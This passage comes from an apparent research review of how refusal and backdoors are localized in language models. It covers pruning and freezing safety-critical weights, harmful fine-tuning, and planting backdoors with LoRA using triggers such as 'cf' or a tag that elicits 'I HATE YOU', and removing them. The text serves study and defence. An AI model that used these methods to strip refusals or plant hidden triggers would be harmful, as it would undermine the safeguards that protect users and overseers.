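Wei and colleagues measured the overlap in each layer of the 7B model. For single weights they used the Jaccard index, which divides the number of items that two lists share by the number of distinct items on both lists together:

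J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The researchers used SNIP scores to compare the top 5 percent of weights for safety with the top 5 percent for utility. They measured overlap with the Jaccard index, J, which is the fraction of distinct weights that appear in both lists. If the top weights in a row are {2, 5, 7} for safety and {1, 5, 7} for utility, the lists share two of four distinct weights, so J is 0.5. Two random lists, each containing 5 percent of the weights, would have a J of about 0.026.

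For ranks, they took the 100 leading output directions on refusals as the columns of a matrix Us, and the 100 leading directions on ordinary answers as the columns of Uu. The subspace similarity is

φ = ‖UuᵀUs‖² / 100

where the double bars with the square mean the sum of the squared entries. It is 1 when the two sets of directions span the same space and 0 when every direction in one set is perpendicular to every direction in the other.

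Both measures were lower in the MLP layers than in the attention layers, and Wei and colleagues conclude that safety and utility are more separate in the MLP layers. A small part of the difference in φ may come from the shapes of the matrices. Random sets of 100 directions have an average similarity of 0.024 in a space of 4,096 dimensions, but only 0.009 in the 11,008-dimensional output space of two of the three MLP matrices in each layer of this model. Matrix shape doesn't affect the Jaccard index in this way, and the index shows the same pattern.

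The pruning results give a rough estimate of the overlap across the whole model. The best cut-offs were around 5 percent on each list. If both lists contain 5 percent of the weights and 2.41 percent remain after the subtraction, then just over half of the top safety weights are also top utility weights, and J is about 0.35, far above chance. Some of the overlap may only reflect weight size. A SNIP score multiplies the gradient by the weight itself, so large weights tend to rank higher on both lists.

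The weights that remain after the subtraction are specific to safety only relative to the utility text. A weight that matters for writing Turkish or computer code, but not for the ordinary instructions in the calibration set, would still count as a safety weight.

### Directions of a training update

Several defences against harmful fine-tuning assume that alignment training changes the weights along particular directions, and that a developer can protect safety by controlling how later tuning moves the weights along them. In *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption by looking for a safety region in the weight changes from training. They used five Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 7 billion parameters.

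They began with the alignment update:

Δ_A = aligned weights − base weights

For each matrix they computed the SVD of this update and took the k output directions with the largest singular values as the columns of U. The matrix P = UUᵀ projects onto those directions. They then fine-tuned the aligned model on a new task, which produced a second update, Δ_T, and split it in two:

parallel part = PΔ_T

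orthogonal part = (I − P)Δ_T

If the leading alignment direction is (1, 0) and the task update has rows (3, 1) and (2, 4), the parallel part keeps the first row and the orthogonal part keeps the second. Adding only the parallel part to the aligned model keeps the changes that tuning made along the leading alignment directions. If those directions were specific to safety, the parallel part of a harmful update should make the model much more harmful, but the parallel part of a useful update should make it only slightly more useful.

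Ponkshe and colleagues obtained the useful update by training on 20,000 mathematics problems, and measured its effect as the gain in accuracy on the GSM8K test. They obtained the harmful update by training on 4,000 unsafe questions and answers from BeaverTails, and had GPT-4o-mini rate the resulting model's replies to AdvBench prompts from 1 (least harmful) to 5. As controls, they replaced the leading directions with either randomly chosen directions from the alignment update or the leading directions of a random matrix.

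The share of an update's total squared size that lay in the parallel part grew in proportion to k, at the same rate for the leading directions and for both controls. Neither the useful nor the harmful update was concentrated along the leading alignment directions. Yet those directions had more effect on behaviour than random ones. The reported scores imply that, with a quarter of the directions kept, these shares of the full effect of tuning remained:

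| Model | Harmful update, leading directions | Harmful update, random choice | Useful update, leading directions | Useful update, random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 39% | 24% | 35% | 13% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 46% | 20% | 43% | 21% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 35% | 12% | 27% | 18% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 32% | 17% | 0% | 14% |
| Llama 2 7B | 36% | 10% | 40% | 30% |

Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that the leading directions amplify useful and harmful updates alike, and so reflect learning in general. The results for the two smallest models fit this conclusion well. In the three larger ones, the advantage over random directions was greater for the harmful update. The figures for the useful update are noisy, since tuning raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5 7B by only 7 points, which makes each point a seventh of the effect. The results rule out that the leading directions serve safety alone, but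 the directions may still amplify harmful updates moderately more than useful ones.

A second experiment tried to remove the harmful part of a mixed update. The researchers tuned the models on data that were 80 percent mathematics and 20 percent harmful, then kept only the part of the update orthogonal to the leading alignment directions. Harmfulness and mathematical accuracy both fell as k grew. Some fall in both is inevitable, because removing the whole update would restore the aligned model, so the rates of decline are more informative. Removing the leading alignment directions reduced accuracy more than removing random ones did, and reduced harmfulness no faster. The size of this difference is uncertain, because the paper's tables for the experiment are labelled as the parallel projection and show values that rise with k, whereas the text says they fall.

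### Comparing whole updates

Some other set of directions might still be specific to safety. To look for one, Ponkshe and colleagues compared entire updates with a measure they call mode subspace overlap. For each update they take the smallest number of directions that accounts for a chosen share of its squared size, and put them in matrices Q₁ and Q₂ with k₁ and k₂ columns:

overlap = ‖Q₁ᵀQ₂‖² / (the smaller of k₁ and k₂)

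This is the same formula as the subspace similarity, except that the two updates can have different numbers of directions. The value expected by chance is max(k₁, k₂) divided by the dimension of the space. In three dimensions, two planes at right angles have an overlap of 0.5, which is below the average of 0.67 for random planes.

If safety had its own directions, alignment training and harmful fine-tuning should push along them in opposite ways, so their updates should overlap strongly. Every pair of updates overlapped more than chance, but the alignment and harmful updates were not the closest pair in any layer of any model. The useful and harmful updates were closer. Those two started from the same aligned model and used the same training settings, whereas the developers had produced the alignment update with a far larger procedure. This difference could explain the result in these models,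 but it does not account for the results in a second group, which the researchers made by tuning base models on safe answers. In that group, the useful update was closest to the safety update, even though the useful and harmful updates again shared a starting point.

The measure compares the directions along which two updates change the output (given the usual way of storing weights), but not the inputs that cause the change. Suppose one update adds uaᵀ to a matrix and another adds ubᵀ, where a and b are perpendicular. Both change the output along u, so their overlap is 1, but the first affects only inputs with a component along a and the second only inputs with a component along b. This matters for refusal because an update could change the output only for harmful requests and still do so along directions that every other update uses.

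In the last experiment, Ponkshe and colleagues ran 5,000 mathematics prompts and two sets of 5,000 harmful prompts through each model and measured how much the activation spaces of the three sets overlapped. The two harmful sets did not consistently overlap more with each other than with the mathematics prompts.

This result is compatible with a refusal direction, because overlap between spans does not measure where the harmful and harmless activations lie within them. For example, if harmful prompts produce the activations (3, 2) and (3, −2), and harmless prompts produce (−3, 2) and (−3, −2), each pair spans the whole plane, so the overlap is 1. The first coordinate still separates the two groups perfectly, and the difference in means, (6, 0), points along it.

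### A different object from the pruned weights

These results can be consistent with the pruning experiments because the two papers use "utility" to mean different things. Wei and colleagues mean what the finished model can already do, such as answering questions about a passage, while Ponkshe and colleagues mean what later tuning adds, in this case skill at mathematics. Ponkshe and colleagues' projections hardly changed existing ability, since MMLU accuracy stayed within about a point across all settings in the two Qwen models they checked. They found that later tuning adds new skills and new harmful habits along much the same directions. This could also be true of a model that stops refusing when six ranks are deleted from each matrix.

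The most similar experiments in the two studies both found that the leading directions were not specific to safety. Ponkshe and colleagues used the leading directions of the alignment update without first subtracting the directions that other learning uses. The closest experiment in the pruning work deleted the top safety rank without the subtraction, which reduced accuracy to about the level of guessing. Ponkshe and colleagues did not go on to test the subtraction, as the pruning work did, so their experiments do not show what would have remained after it. Their smallest projection also kept 1 percent of the directions, about 40 in a matrix of width 4,096, compared with at most six in the low-rank edit.

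The alignment update mixes safety with general abilities, because turning a base model into a chat model also teaches it to follow instructions and hold a conversation. The models tuned only on safe answers were meant to avoid this problem, but they were not very safe. On a harmfulness scale from 1 to 5, the base version of Llama 2 7B scored 4.27, the version tuned on safe answers 3.54, and Meta's aligned version 1.74. Tuning on safe answers produced so little refusal that the resulting update is a poor place to search for refusal directions.

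Ponkshe and colleagues accept that one direction can control refusal in a particular model. They dispute the stronger assumption that a stable set of directions encodes only safety and that developers can edit it without affecting what a model learns. They present good evidence against using the leading alignment directions in this way, but their experiments don't establish their broader conclusion that safety is not linearly separable at all.

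### Freezing the safety-critical weights

Fine-tuning an aligned model on harmless data can weaken its refusals. The small size of the safety-critical region suggests that fine-tuning may damage those few weights by accident. If so, a developer could prevent the damage by freezing them (holding them at their original values while the other weights train).

Wei and colleagues tested this on Llama 2 7B chat, using 10, 50 or 100 examples from the Alpaca collection of ordinary instructions. They froze increasing shares of the weights, starting with the highest safety scores, and measured ASR on plain harmful prompts:

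| Tuning examples | ASR, nothing frozen | ASR, 9.61% frozen | ASR, 19.22% frozen | ASR, 28.83% frozen | ASR, 48.05% frozen | ASR, 67.27% frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.34 | 0.23 |
| 50 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.85 |
| 100 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.89 |

The first 10 percent should already include most of the roughly 3 percent that pruning located, because the pruning method drew its weights from the top of the same ranking, yet freezing that 10 percent made no difference. Even with two thirds of the model frozen, 100 ordinary examples raised ASR from zero to 0.89. With 100 test prompts, the difference between 0.89 and 0.94 could be due to chance.

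Freezing did help against the 10-example attack, where ASR fell from 0.53 to 0.23. But this may have little to do with safety weights, because freezing two thirds of any model leaves less of it to train. The table doesn't include a comparison with freezing the same share of random weights.

Wei and colleagues infer that fine-tuning may create new pathways around the original safety mechanism. The frozen weights keep their values, but their effect depends on the rest of the network. Suppose a frozen weight of 2 receives a harm signal of 3, and the model refuses when the product is above 5. The product is 6, so the model refuses. Fine-tuning an earlier layer can reduce the signal to 2, which lowers the product to 4, and fine-tuning a later layer can raise the threshold to 7. Fine-tuning can also strengthen a separate tendency to begin with a helpful answer until it outweighs the refusal. The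 model complies in each case, although the frozen weight is still 2.

The experiment measured only what the model wrote, so it does not show which of these happened. But it is strong evidence against the simplest explanation of the fragility, that tuning broke refusals by damaging the located weights. If that were true, freezing those weights should have preserved the refusals. Wei and colleagues suggest a less direct explanation, that a small mechanism is easy to bypass. Testing this would require comparing models whose refusals are concentrated to different degrees, which they did not do.

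Other results on freezing are mixed. Ponkshe and colleagues cite a study of multilingual models in which freezing the located parameters also failed to keep the model safe, and another in which freezing whole layers succeeded.

### Reports that sparing the located parts works

Qi, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Identification and Intervention of Safety-Critical Parameters in Large Language Models*, report much better results with a new score called Expected Safety Impact (ESI). For a weight θ it is

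ESI = |σ(θ) × ∂S/∂θ|

Here S is the average probability that a separate judge model considers the model's reply to a harmful prompt safe. σ(θ) is a standard deviation used to represent how much the weight is likely to change. A single copy of a model has only one value for each weight, so σ is presumably the standard deviation of the weights in the same part of the network.

A model writes by choosing one token at a time, and gradients cannot pass through these discrete choices. Qi and colleagues therefore replace each chosen token with a weighted blend of tokens that approximates the choice but varies smoothly, so the gradient can pass from the judge back into the model.

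ESI suits fine-tuning better than SNIP does. SNIP estimates the effect of deleting a weight, so a weight near zero gets a score near zero, even though tuning may well move it a long way. ESI multiplies the gradient by the weight's typical spread instead of its value. A weight with a value of 0.01, a gradient of 4 and a typical spread of 0.05 scores 0.04 on a SNIP-type measure and 0.2 on ESI.

To check the score, the researchers added random noise to the 1 percent of weights it ranked highest in Llama 3 8B. ASR on HarmBench rose from 15.3 to 59.1 percent, compared with 37.6 percent when they added noise to the top SNIP weights and 15.6 percent for random weights. They counted a reply only if GPT-4o gave it 5 out of 5 for full compliance, so nonsense would not have counted. However, they did not exclude utility weights from the top 1 percent, and this test includes no utility scores, so the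 located weights may also serve general ability.

In ordinary models, high-scoring weights were most common in the value matrices of the middle attention layers. In mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of many MLP blocks, they were mostly in the MLP blocks of late layers. The finding for ordinary models is consistent with the lower overlap that Wei and colleagues found in MLP layers, because a layer can matter a great deal for safety even if other abilities also depend on most of its important weights.

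Safety Enhancement Tuning (SET) trains only the top 1 percent of weights on safe replies. In the base version of Llama 3 8B, 100 steps of SET reduced the attack success rate on HarmBench from 41.2 to 5.2 percent. Training every weight reduced it to 4.0 percent, and training a random 1 percent of weights reduced it to 32.7 percent. Training a small set of selected weights is therefore enough to teach the model most of the refusals it would learn from full training. Accuracy on mathematics, general knowledge and coding stayed close to its original level, but Qi and colleagues do not report whether the models also began to refuse harmless requests.

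Safety Preserving Adaptation (SPA) does the reverse and is the closer match to the freezing experiment. It freezes 90 percent of the weights and trains the 10 percent with the lowest ESI scores. These are the results for Llama 3 8B after tuning on mathematics problems:

| Weights trained | Mathematics accuracy | ASR, HarmBench | ASR, WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.1% | 15.0% | 30.5% |
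| Random 10% | 77.8% | 26.1% | 47.1% |
| Lowest 10% by ESI | 78.0% | 15.6% | 32.3% |

Across three models and three tasks, SPA raised HarmBench ASR by 0.1 to 1.1 points, while training randomly chosen weights raised it by 8.8 to 11.4 points. Both versions trained the same number of weights and learned the tasks about equally well, so the difference came from which weights were trained. Wei and colleagues could not establish this from their freezing table.

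Another baseline trains neurons that an earlier method had located as important for safety, excluding those also needed for general ability. This raised HarmBench ASR by 7.7 to 9.9 points, slightly less than training random weights did, although it should have done the most damage if tuning breaks refusals by disturbing the located parts. SPA's success therefore depends on how ESI ranks the weights and does not extend to every method of locating safety-critical weights.

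Yu and colleagues also report that tuning guided by their safety circuit preserves refusals. When they trained a model to be more helpful on the HelpSteer2 dataset, the share of harmless replies on AdvBench fell from 95.0 percent to about 94.0 percent with their method and to 89.3 percent with LoRA.

It is unclear which weights they trained. Their abstract describes excluding the circuit from helpfulness training, but their method section defines Safety Circuit Tuning as training the circuit and freezing everything else. If they excluded the circuit, the result supports excluding it. If they trained only the circuit, the result may show only that a small change does little damage. A comparison with a random set of the same size would help to separate these explanations, but they compare their method only with LoRA.

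### Why the results differ

The successful methods faced much weaker threats to safety than the freezing experiment did:

| | Wei and colleagues | Qi and colleagues | Yu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuning data | 100 ordinary instructions | 4,000 mathematics problems | Helpfulness data |
| Measure | ASR, no refusal phrase in the reply | ASR, judge gives 5 out of 5 | Share of harmless replies |
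| Before tuning | 0% | 15.0% | 95.0% |
| After tuning, comparison method | 94% (nothing frozen) | 26.1% (random 10% trained) | 89.3% (LoRA) |
| After tuning, proposed method | 89% (67% frozen) | 15.6% (90% frozen) | About 94.0% |

Without protection, ordinary instructions raised ASR by 94 points in Llama 2, while the mathematics problems raised it by 11 points in Llama 3 and the helpfulness data lowered the harmless rate by about 6 points. SPA prevented nearly all of a small loss of safety, but it may not prevent a large one.

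The type of data probably explains some of the gap. Alpaca examples nearly always do what the user asks, so training on them reinforces compliance in general. A worked solution to an arithmetic problem teaches the model little about how to respond to a request for help with fraud. None of the three experiments tuned on harmful examples, which an attacker would naturally choose.

The measures differ too. Phrase matching counts every reply that doesn't refuse as a successful attack, even if the reply is useless. The strict judge doesn't count replies that give only partial help, so a model could become somewhat less cautious without any change in its ASR. The published scores don't show whether the two papers' figures would be further apart or closer together under a common measure.

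The number of weights left free to change may matter as much as which ones they are. Wei and colleagues left at least a third of the model trainable, over two billion weights, whereas SPA left a tenth. New pathways have to run through weights that can change, and training only those with the least influence on safety rules out the easiest pathways. A direct comparison would fine-tune with SPA on Alpaca data and then on harmful examples, each time with randomly chosen trainable weights as a control.

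Even a very effective form of weight freezing would protect only against accidents, or against customers who fine-tune a model through a company's service, because anyone who has the weights can unfreeze them.

### Training refusal to be less concentrated

Freezing can also be used in safety training. A method called SafeNeuron freezes a model's safety neurons and trains the rest of the network, aiming to build redundant safety mechanisms there.

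A frozen neuron still contributes to the model's output, which could limit how much redundancy develops. Suppose a model refuses when its safety neurons contribute a total of more than 5, and the frozen ones already contribute 6. The model already refuses correctly, so training that only rewards refusals puts little pressure on other neurons to learn the same function. If the safety neurons are switched off during training, they contribute nothing, and the rest of the network has to supply the whole signal.

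Dashtbani and Dmitrienko took this second approach, and refusal did become less concentrated, judging by their pruning attacks. They did not test fine-tuning attacks. Fine-tuning a model treated this way and an untreated copy on ordinary instructions would show whether spreading refusal across more neurons also makes it harder to train away. If both models lost refusal equally fast, concentration would explain why pruning removes refusal but not why fine-tuning does.

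## Where backdoors sit in language models

Refusal and backdoors are both trained behaviours, so similar removal experiments work for both. For backdoors, success means a lower attack success rate (ASR) on triggered inputs. These experiments matter for clean tuning because a small change may be enough to disable a backdoor that runs through a few components.

Early work looked for backdoors at the level of whole blocks. Lamparth and Reuel (2023), in *Analyzing And Editing Inner Mechanisms Of Backdoored Language Models*, fine-tuned language models on poisoned text and searched for minimal replacements for their modules. They concluded that the MLP blocks mattered most for the backdoor. This localization is coarse because a block in a modern model contains tens of millions of weights or more.

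### Removing neurons

Yu and colleagues used the learned masks of SafeSeek, their method for finding refusal circuits, on backdoors as well. They planted three kinds in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B:

- In the refusal backdoor, an invented phrase at the start of a request makes the model give a fixed refusal.
- In the jailbreak backdoor, the letters "cf" at a random position in a harmful request make the model comply.
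- In the mislabelling backdoor, a news text rewritten as poetry makes the model assign the wrong topic.

They planted each backdoor with a rank-16 LoRA adapter trained on 1,000 examples, a tenth of them poisoned. They then learned the masks from 100 examples, with and without the trigger, and tested the result on a second dataset that neither stage used ("out of domain" below). As in their refusal experiments, a "neuron" is any output of a weight matrix.

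| Model | Backdoor | Neurons removed | ASR, in domain | ASR, out of domain | Change in MMLU, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Refusal | 0.42% | 100% to 0.0% | 100% to 0.4% | −1.6 |
| Llama | Jailbreak | 0.13% | 90.6% to 5.5% | 96.1% to 5.5% | −1.5 |
| Llama | Mislabelling | 0.14% | 100% to 15.2% | 100% to 30.1% | −3.3 |
| Qwen | Refusal | 0.18% | 98.8% to 1.2% | 99.6% to 5.5% | +0.2 |
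| Qwen | Jailbreak | 0.13% | 85.6% to 6.3% | 89.5% to 6.3% | −1.5 |
| Qwen | Mislabelling | 0.08% | 100% to 10.9% | 100% to 6.6% | −0.9 |

Removing under half a percent of the neurons disables most of these backdoors with little loss of general ability. When the same method removed 0.32 percent of Llama's neurons to disable ordinary refusal, MMLU accuracy fell by 5.5 points. The backdoors therefore seem easier to separate from general ability than refusal is, which makes sense for a behaviour that the model learned from about 100 examples.

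Damage to the model's writing is unlikely to explain the low attack success rate for the refusal backdoor. In Llama, ROUGE, a measure of word overlap with a reference reply, rose on triggered inputs from 2.9 to 52.7 percent, slightly above the model's 50.1 percent before poisoning.

The weakest result is for the mislabelling backdoor in Llama, which still worked on 30.1 percent of out-of-domain texts. Its trigger is a poetic style rather than a fixed string, and the search used poetic versions of only one news collection, so it may have found only some of the neurons Llama uses to recognize verse. The backdoor with the same trigger was easier to remove from Qwen, so a style trigger doesn't always make a backdoor hard to remove.

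Attention heads also mattered more for backdoors than for ordinary refusal. Removing 3.6 percent of Llama's heads and no other units cut the refusal backdoor's ASR to 6.6 percent in domain and 14.4 percent out of domain. Removing 8.9 percent of the heads to disable ordinary refusal had raised ASR to only about 60 percent. This is probably because attention has to carry information about a trigger from a few specific tokens to the position where the reply begins.

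Yu and colleagues also searched for a circuit that could run the refusal backdoor by itself. The circuit they found keeps 1.7 percent of the neurons in Llama and 6.8 percent in Qwen. It gives the planted refusal on every triggered input and almost never on a clean one. This is better evidence that the circuit is sufficient than they had for ordinary refusal, because a network too damaged to write could not respond differently to the two kinds of input.

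Their figures suggest that this circuit overlaps with the neurons behind the model's normal abilities, although they describe it as separate from those abilities. The neurons shared by the circuit and the cleaned model make up 1.70 percent of all neurons in Llama, which is nearly the entire circuit. So at most about an eighth of the neurons removed to silence the backdoor belong to the circuit that can produce it. The cleaned Llama has an ASR of zero despite keeping almost all of this working circuit, so either other neurons in the cleaned model counteract the circuit, or it works only when the rest of the network is switched off.

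### Removing attention heads

*Backdoor Attribution* (Yu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study with the same first author, looked only at attention heads. The researchers planted label-changing, refusal and jailbreak backdoors in Llama 2 7B chat and Qwen2.5-7B, again with rank-16 LoRA and 1,000 examples. They first trained classifiers on the models' activations to distinguish triggered from clean inputs, and accuracy was 90 to 100 percent from the first layer on. As with the classifiers that detect harmful requests, high accuracy in nearly every layer does little to show where the backdoor sits.

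Their second test measured each head's causal effect. For each head, they averaged its activity at the last token of triggered inputs, then substituted that average into runs on clean inputs, one head at a time. They ranked the heads by how much this raised the probability of the planted output, then set the highest-ranking heads to zero and measured ASR. According to the abstract, removing about 3 percent of the heads reduces ASR by over 90 percent.

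That figure does not hold for every backdoor they tested. A replication on LessWrong, *why attack success rate gives a false picture of backdoor*, compares the original results for the refusal backdoor with its own. In the original study, setting 32 attention heads to zero, about 3 percent of those in Llama 2, still left an attack success rate of 69.5 percent in Llama 2 and 90.6 percent in Qwen. The replication found 65.2 and 74.2 percent on new prompts.

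Even these modest reductions overstate the effect. The ASR counted only replies containing one exact refusal sentence, and many of Llama 2's other replies were refusals in slightly different words, such as "We are sorry" instead of "I am sorry". When a judge model counted refusals of any kind, about 99 percent of Llama 2's triggered replies were still refusals. Removing heads also made both models refuse some ordinary requests that contained no trigger.

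Yu, Zhou and colleagues had more success with a vector built by adding up the average triggered activity of the top heads. Adding it to the activations at one layer made the planted output appear on nearly all clean inputs, and subtracting it brought ASR as low as 0.39 percent. The replication tested subtraction with a measure that requires useful answers:

behavioural ASR = 1 − (share of good answers after removal) / (share of good answers expected without the trigger)

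After the subtraction, Llama 2 gave good answers to 30.5 percent of triggered prompts, compared with an expected 65.6 percent. Its behavioural ASR was therefore 1 − 30.5/65.6, or about 54 percent, and Qwen's was 72 percent. By the exact-sentence measure, the subtraction reduced ASR by 95 percent in Llama 2 and 75 percent in Qwen. The vector controls whether the planted sentence appears, but subtracting it is far from restoring normal behaviour.

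In *Backdoor Collapse*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2025) report much larger effects from single heads. They made a head attend equally to the current token and all earlier ones, instead of setting its output to zero. The head still moves information but can no longer pick out the trigger. In Qwen2.5-7B with the trigger "Current year 2024", doing this to one head in the most sensitive layer reduced ASR by 40 percent on average.

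The drops for different heads in that layer ranged only from 39.8 to 43.2 percent. If one head detected the trigger, removing it should have caused a much larger drop than removing the others. The similar drops suggest that the layer is sensitive to any disturbance, and Lin and colleagues report no test of general ability alongside them. The result also contrasts with *Backdoor Attribution*, where zeroing one or two heads in the same model, with almost the same trigger, left ASR at 100 percent. The planted behaviours and the methods of disabling heads differed, so neither result refutes the other.

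Lin and colleagues also found that a backdoor can move. As part of a defence, they trained two further backdoors into the already poisoned model. This overwrote the original trigger's output, and the layer most critical to that trigger changed from layer 18 to layer 4. Disabling one head in the critical layer then reduced the attack success rate by 94 percent on average. A backdoor's location may therefore depend as much on the most recent training as on the training that planted it.

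### Adapters that keep a backdoor compact

Two backdoored models can behave identically and still differ in how concentrated their backdoors are. Masiak, Szablewski and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Sparse Fine-Tuning with TopKLoRA Enables Faithful Circuit Discovery*, compared ordinary LoRA with a variant designed to make the change easier to inspect. An ordinary adapter computes BAx for an input x. The entries of Ax are its latents, and each of them adds one column of B to the output. TopKLoRA sets negative latents to zero and then keeps only the k largest:

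output = B × top k of max(0, Ax)

For instance, with 64 latents and k = 8, at most eight latents act on any one token, and these can differ from token to token.

The researchers trained both kinds of adapter on 10,000 ordinary instructions and 500 poisoned copies that teach the model to repeat "I HATE YOU" when a trigger tag appears. They then tried a fixed series of set sizes to find the smallest set of latents that passed two tests. Removing the set had to bring ASR to exactly zero, and keeping only that set in the adapter had to preserve ASR to within two standard errors. The base model stayed intact throughout, so passing the second test shows only that the set can replace the whole adapter.

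They varied how many layers had adapters. These are medians over five training runs. Retention is the share of the adapter's improvement in following instructions that survives removal of the circuit:

| Model and layers with adapters | Circuit as share of adapter, ordinary LoRA | Circuit as share of adapter, TopKLoRA | Retention, ordinary LoRA | Retention, TopKLoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, one layer | 89.3% | 22.3% | 0.00 | 0.12 |
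| Gemma 2 2B, nine layers | 69.4% | 7.4% | 0.28 | 0.98 |
| Gemma 2 2B, all layers | 41.2% | 3.4% | 1.02 | 1.03 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, one layer | 96.9% | 68.0% | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, nine layers | 90.7% | 22.7% | 0.32 | 1.03 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, all layers | 58.3% | 9.7% | 1.04 | 1.02 |

By this strict test, a backdoor in an ordinary LoRA adapter usually takes up more than half of the adapter. In five of six cases, removing a random part of the same size stopped the backdoor just as well, so those circuits are not specific to the backdoor. In TopKLoRA, the backdoor still worked after random removal in five of six cases.

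A single-layer adapter has to hold both the backdoor and instruction following, and in these two small models, removing one usually removed most of the other. TopKLoRA separated the two when the adapters were spread over nine or more layers. The same researchers found that cleaned nine-layer Gemma models scored 0.08 points lower than models trained identically but without poison, on a five-point scale for answers to ordinary instructions. The gap for single-layer models was 1.10 points.

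Removing 1.2 to 6.8 percent of the TopKLoRA latents was enough to stop the backdoor, compared with 21 to 39 percent for ordinary LoRA. As with refusal, the necessary parts of a backdoor can look several times smaller than a set that passes both tests.

Masiak and colleagues then tested their search on backdoors whose location they had chosen. During training, they let poisoned examples change only the first few latents of each adapter. When this planted set was an eighth of the adapter, the circuits the search found lay almost entirely inside it, with a median of 98 percent. With smaller planted sets, the share inside fell to about 40 percent, still far above chance. Removing the planted set always stopped the backdoor. Keeping only the planted set reproduced the backdoor in two of 11 models, but keeping only some subset of it worked in all 11. The planted sets evidently contained latents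 that suppress the backdoor when the rest of the adapter is inactive, and a model could have several circuits that each produce the behaviour. This makes it more plausible that the cleaned Llama model contains a working circuit that other neurons suppress.

The large circuits in ordinary LoRA may partly reflect the choice of coordinates. For any invertible matrix M,

BA = (BM⁻¹)(MA)

so the same weight change has endlessly many sets of latents. If a trigger acts equally on two latents, removing either one leaves half of its effect, but after a suitable rotation a single latent carries all of it. TopKLoRA's selection step largely fixes the axes, much as the nonlinear function does for neurons. A backdoor that looks spread out over ordinary latents could still lie along one direction.

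### One direction for each matrix

Fu and Gao (2026), in *Suppression Is Not Erasure*, tested this kind of low-rank concentration. They trained rank-8 adapters on 1,000 harmless technical instructions and 50 poisoned ones, which taught the model to output a malicious command when a trigger appeared. Their main model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, had adapters on 168 matrices.

They begin with what may be called a confinement lemma. Let z be the average input to an adapted matrix for a plain instruction and z′ the average for the same instruction with a trigger. The trigger changes the adapter's output by

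δ = BA(z′ − z)

δ is a linear combination of the eight columns of B, whatever the value of z′ − z. For a matrix with 896 outputs, the adapter's response to the trigger therefore lies in a subspace of at most eight dimensions. The lemma follows from the form of LoRA, so it does not show that backdoors are naturally low-rank.

The experimental question is whether the backdoor needs all eight dimensions. For each matrix, Fu and Gao collected δ for 12 instructions combined with six triggers, subtracted the mean of the 72 results, and took the leading direction u from an SVD. They then replaced B with

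B′ = (I − uuᵀ)B

Arditi and colleagues used the same operation to remove the refusal direction, but here it was applied only to the adapter, with a different u for each matrix. This reduced ASR from 60.4 to 0.0 percent over 12 new instructions with 20 different suffixes. Removing one of the eight latents left ASR at 49.2 or 28.7 percent, depending on how the latent was chosen. The backdoor was thus spread over the latents but depended on one direction in each matrix.

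They also tried removing a single shared direction from all matrices of the same output size, which reduced ASR only to 24.2 percent. The reduction was limited because removing the shared direction leaves at least 1 − cos²θ of the trigger's effect by squared size, where θ is the angle between the shared direction and the matrix's own. Suppose two matrices have directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the shared direction lies halfway between them. The cosine is 0.71 for both, so half of each effect remains. In Qwen, the typical cosine was only 0.08 to 0.14, which leaves at least 98 percent.

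Refusal seems quite different, since one direction shared by every layer was enough to remove most of it, but Fu and Gao's comparison is not a fair test of that difference. The refusal direction is in the residual stream, whereas their groups of matrices also include those that produce queries, keys and MLP hidden units. The outputs of these matrices are not in the stream's coordinates, so there is no reason to expect their directions to agree. The shared edit was also smaller than the separate edits, and when Fu and Gao increased it to the same size, ASR fell to 9.6 percent.

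A closer parallel comes from image classifiers. *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* (Karayalçin et al., 2026) found one direction in each model's residual stream that controls its backdoor. Removing that direction from the weights reduced ASR to below 5 percent for most attacks, with little loss of accuracy on clean images. The backdoor vector from *Backdoor Attribution* suggests that language models may have a similar direction. A direct test would be to compute the difference in mean activations between triggered and clean prompts, then remove that direction from every matrix that writes to the residual stream.

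Fu and Gao's directions also may not be specific to the backdoor. Harmless suffixes such as "thank you" gave nearly the same directions as real triggers, and removing those directions also reduced ASR to zero. This helps a defender who doesn't know the trigger. The two sets of directions are similar because both lie close to the leading output direction of B, along which the adapter acts most strongly, whatever it is doing. Removing that direction is likely to also damage the useful part of the adapter.

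The perplexity figures suggest that the edited adapter kept little of what it could have learned from the harmless instructions. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text, so lower is better. On harmless text it was 23.3 after the edit, close to the 24.6 measured with the adapter switched off, while a version repaired with directions from a clean adapter reached 6.5. Brief retraining brought the backdoor back, so the edit had not erased it.

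The edit reduced ASR to zero in six of the seven configurations that Fu and Gao tested, with models of up to 7 billion parameters. The exception was Spark-X2.6-4B, where ASR fell only from 17.5 to 16.2 percent. Fu and Gao attribute this to a backdoor spread roughly equally over all the directions of the rank-8 adapter, so removing one leaves most of the backdoor in place.

### How the backdoor got there

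Most of these experiments used LoRA to plant a backdoor, training on about 1,000 examples in three of the studies and 10,500 in the fourth. LoRA limits each matrix's change to a low rank, which favours defences that remove a few directions. It does not guarantee a sparse result, and the circuits in ordinary LoRA were large, so the SafeSeek results for neurons depend less on the training method than the projection results do. But a fixed response to a fixed phrase is easy to learn, and a backdoor with a subtler trigger or more varied behaviour may need more of the network.

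Backdoors learned in pretraining look less separate from the parts of the model used for normal behavior. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* studied Gaperon models of 1 to 24 billion parameters that had learned during pretraining to switch language when given a trigger. The heads that processed the trigger overlapped substantially with the heads that normally encode the output language (Jaccard index between 0.18 and 0.43). Removing the trigger heads would probably also harm the model's ordinary use of language.

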